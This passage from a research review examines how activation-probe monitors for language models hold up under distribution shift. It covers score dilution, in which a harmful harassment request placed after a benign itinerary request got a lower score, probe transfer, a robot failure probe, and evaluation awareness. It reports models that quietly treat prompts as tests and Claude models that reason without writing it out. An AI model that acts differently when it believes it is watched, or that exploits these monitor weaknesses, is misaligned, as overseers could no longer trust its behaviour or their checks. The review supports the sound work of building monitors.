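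The choice of pooling method mattered much less here than in Gemini, and a plain mean did nearly as well as attention. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas an attack hidden in code depends on one passage. The right method therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Dilution still lowered the probe's score when a request for help with harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

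Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, so training on both sides of a boundary is practical once someone has found it. The synthetic examples still helped when combined with 256 real ones.

The high-stakes study also built a cascade, in which a probe sent the cases closest to its median score to a language model. The study used the median because the probe's scores were too poorly calibrated for 0.5 to mark the point of greatest uncertainty. The cascade then averaged the probe's score with the language model's. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters checked the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, the cascade did as well as that model did alone on every case.

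### Error probes under new conditions

A monitor can also check for wrong answers. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), language models received eight invented name-task pairs, then a block of random tokens, and had to recall the task for one name. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question predicted which task was correct. The monitor's score was the probe's confidence, positive if the probe agreed with the model's answer and negative if it disagreed.

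In the original setting, this score detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher on average across 16 models. The researchers then froze the probe and changed the words, the filler text or the amount of filler. The advantage averaged 0.100 across these changes and was positive in all six models tested. With two changes at once, it remained positive in five of the six.

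A probe can keep its advantage over the model's confidence while becoming less accurate. If the AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and the probe's fell from 0.88 to 0.70, the advantage would grow while the monitor got much worse. Most of the probe's advantage also came from its sign, since its confidence alone was no better than the model's. This probe reads a single token, so extra filler can't dilute its score the way code diluted the Gemini probes' scores. The result shows that a learned direction can remain useful after moderate changes, at least in a simple artificial task.

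### Measuring angles to anchor examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, developed a method that could help when a boundary rotates the hidden states. They describe each request by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. If *g* is the list of numbers formed by joining the request's hidden states from all layers, and *aᵢ* is the same list for anchor *i*, the new description consists of the angles

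*rᵢ* = arccos(*g·aᵢ* ÷ (‖*g*‖ ‖*aᵢ*‖))

The probe learns from these angles instead of from the hidden states, so its output stays the same when the request and the anchors rotate together. For example, a state at 30 degrees is 30 degrees from an anchor at 0 and 60 degrees from an anchor at 90. If all three turn by 50 degrees, both angles stay the same, but a standard probe would still use the old direction.

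The researchers used this to move probes from one model to another without new labels. Standard probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have hidden states of the same size, but anchored probes transferred well. In each kind of task, the anchored probes kept on average at least 85% of the margin between their AUROC and chance (0.5). At that rate, a probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score at least 0.84 on another.

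The same idea might work at a boundary within one model. For Hindi requests, an operator could translate the anchors into Hindi and measure angles to those, so that requests and anchors both belonged to the new regime. Bakker and Louizos did not test this, but they did apply probes to new datasets within one model while keeping the old anchors. When the data changed from competition maths to grade-school maths, anchored probes reached an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for standard probes. Anchoring gave no gain between two safety datasets, where anchored probes scored 0.779 and standard probes 0.783.

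Some probes failed to transfer. A transferred probe for correct maths answers had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the transferred probe could not detect it. The losses were also larger at a fixed false-positive rate than the AUROCs suggest. The researchers leave long prompts to future work.

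### A robot monitor with a labelling problem

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a probe on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. The probe separated the steps shortly before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. This is one of the highest figures for a monitor under distribution shift, but it covers only steps within failed attempts.

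Mahato and Ren trained the probe on labels marking the last 20 steps before a failure but scored it on labels marking the last 15. An automatic detector marked when each failure began, and nobody checked its output. The training and test runs also shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have been detecting familiar moments in those tasks. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the steps before a failure can be separated from other steps in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

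The same probe's AUROC dropped to 0.689 when the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it. The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, even though its threshold was set on undisturbed runs. Even a low false-alarm rate per step adds up over the many steps of a run, as it does over the tokens of a long prompt.

### Test prompts and real use

Developers usually choose thresholds before deployment, on prompts written or collected for testing. Real requests may lie in another regime.

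Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this boundary in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in hidden states across the pairs to get a direction, then tested whether it separated real conversations from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

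The models seldom mentioned the difference. A language model judged their answers to MASK prompts and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Its ratings had little relation to the probe's scores for the same prompts. Pushing hidden states towards the "evaluator" side made signs of test awareness more common in the answers, so the direction can affect what a model writes.

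It is less certain that the direction represents being tested, because MASK prompts also differ from real conversations in topic and format, and the direction might reflect those differences instead. Reporting the best of dozens of layers also overstates the result, particularly since the direction did worse than chance at some layers.

For a monitor's threshold, the direction of the difference matters more than the reason for it. As with refusal margins, a difference at right angles to *w* leaves the average score unchanged, but Heidari and colleagues' results do not show whether the difference is at right angles to *w* for any particular monitor. For the invented monitor at the start, a rise of half a standard deviation in the average score would produce 24,000 extra false alarms per million harmless requests.

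An operator can estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate by running it on real traffic before letting it block anything. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so the share the monitor flags is a fair estimate. The Gemini study did something similar by using traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. Missed attacks are harder to measure, because real attacks are rare and nobody has a complete list of them.

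### Monitors that translate hidden states into text

A probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic, avoid this limit by describing a hidden state in words. One language model turns the hidden state into a short text, a second tries to reconstruct it from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

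Interest in activation monitors has grown because a model's written reasoning may reveal less in future. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. But many monitoring techniques are new, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their limits as poorly understood.

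A regime boundary could affect these translators too. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a translator given an unfamiliar encoding might produce a fluent but false description. The second model's reconstruction error offers a possible check that needs no labels. If the error rises sharply for prompts in Hindi or beyond a certain length, the translator is probably working outside the regimes it learned from. A low error would be less informative, because the two models could share a code that reconstructs the hidden state well but misleads a human reader.
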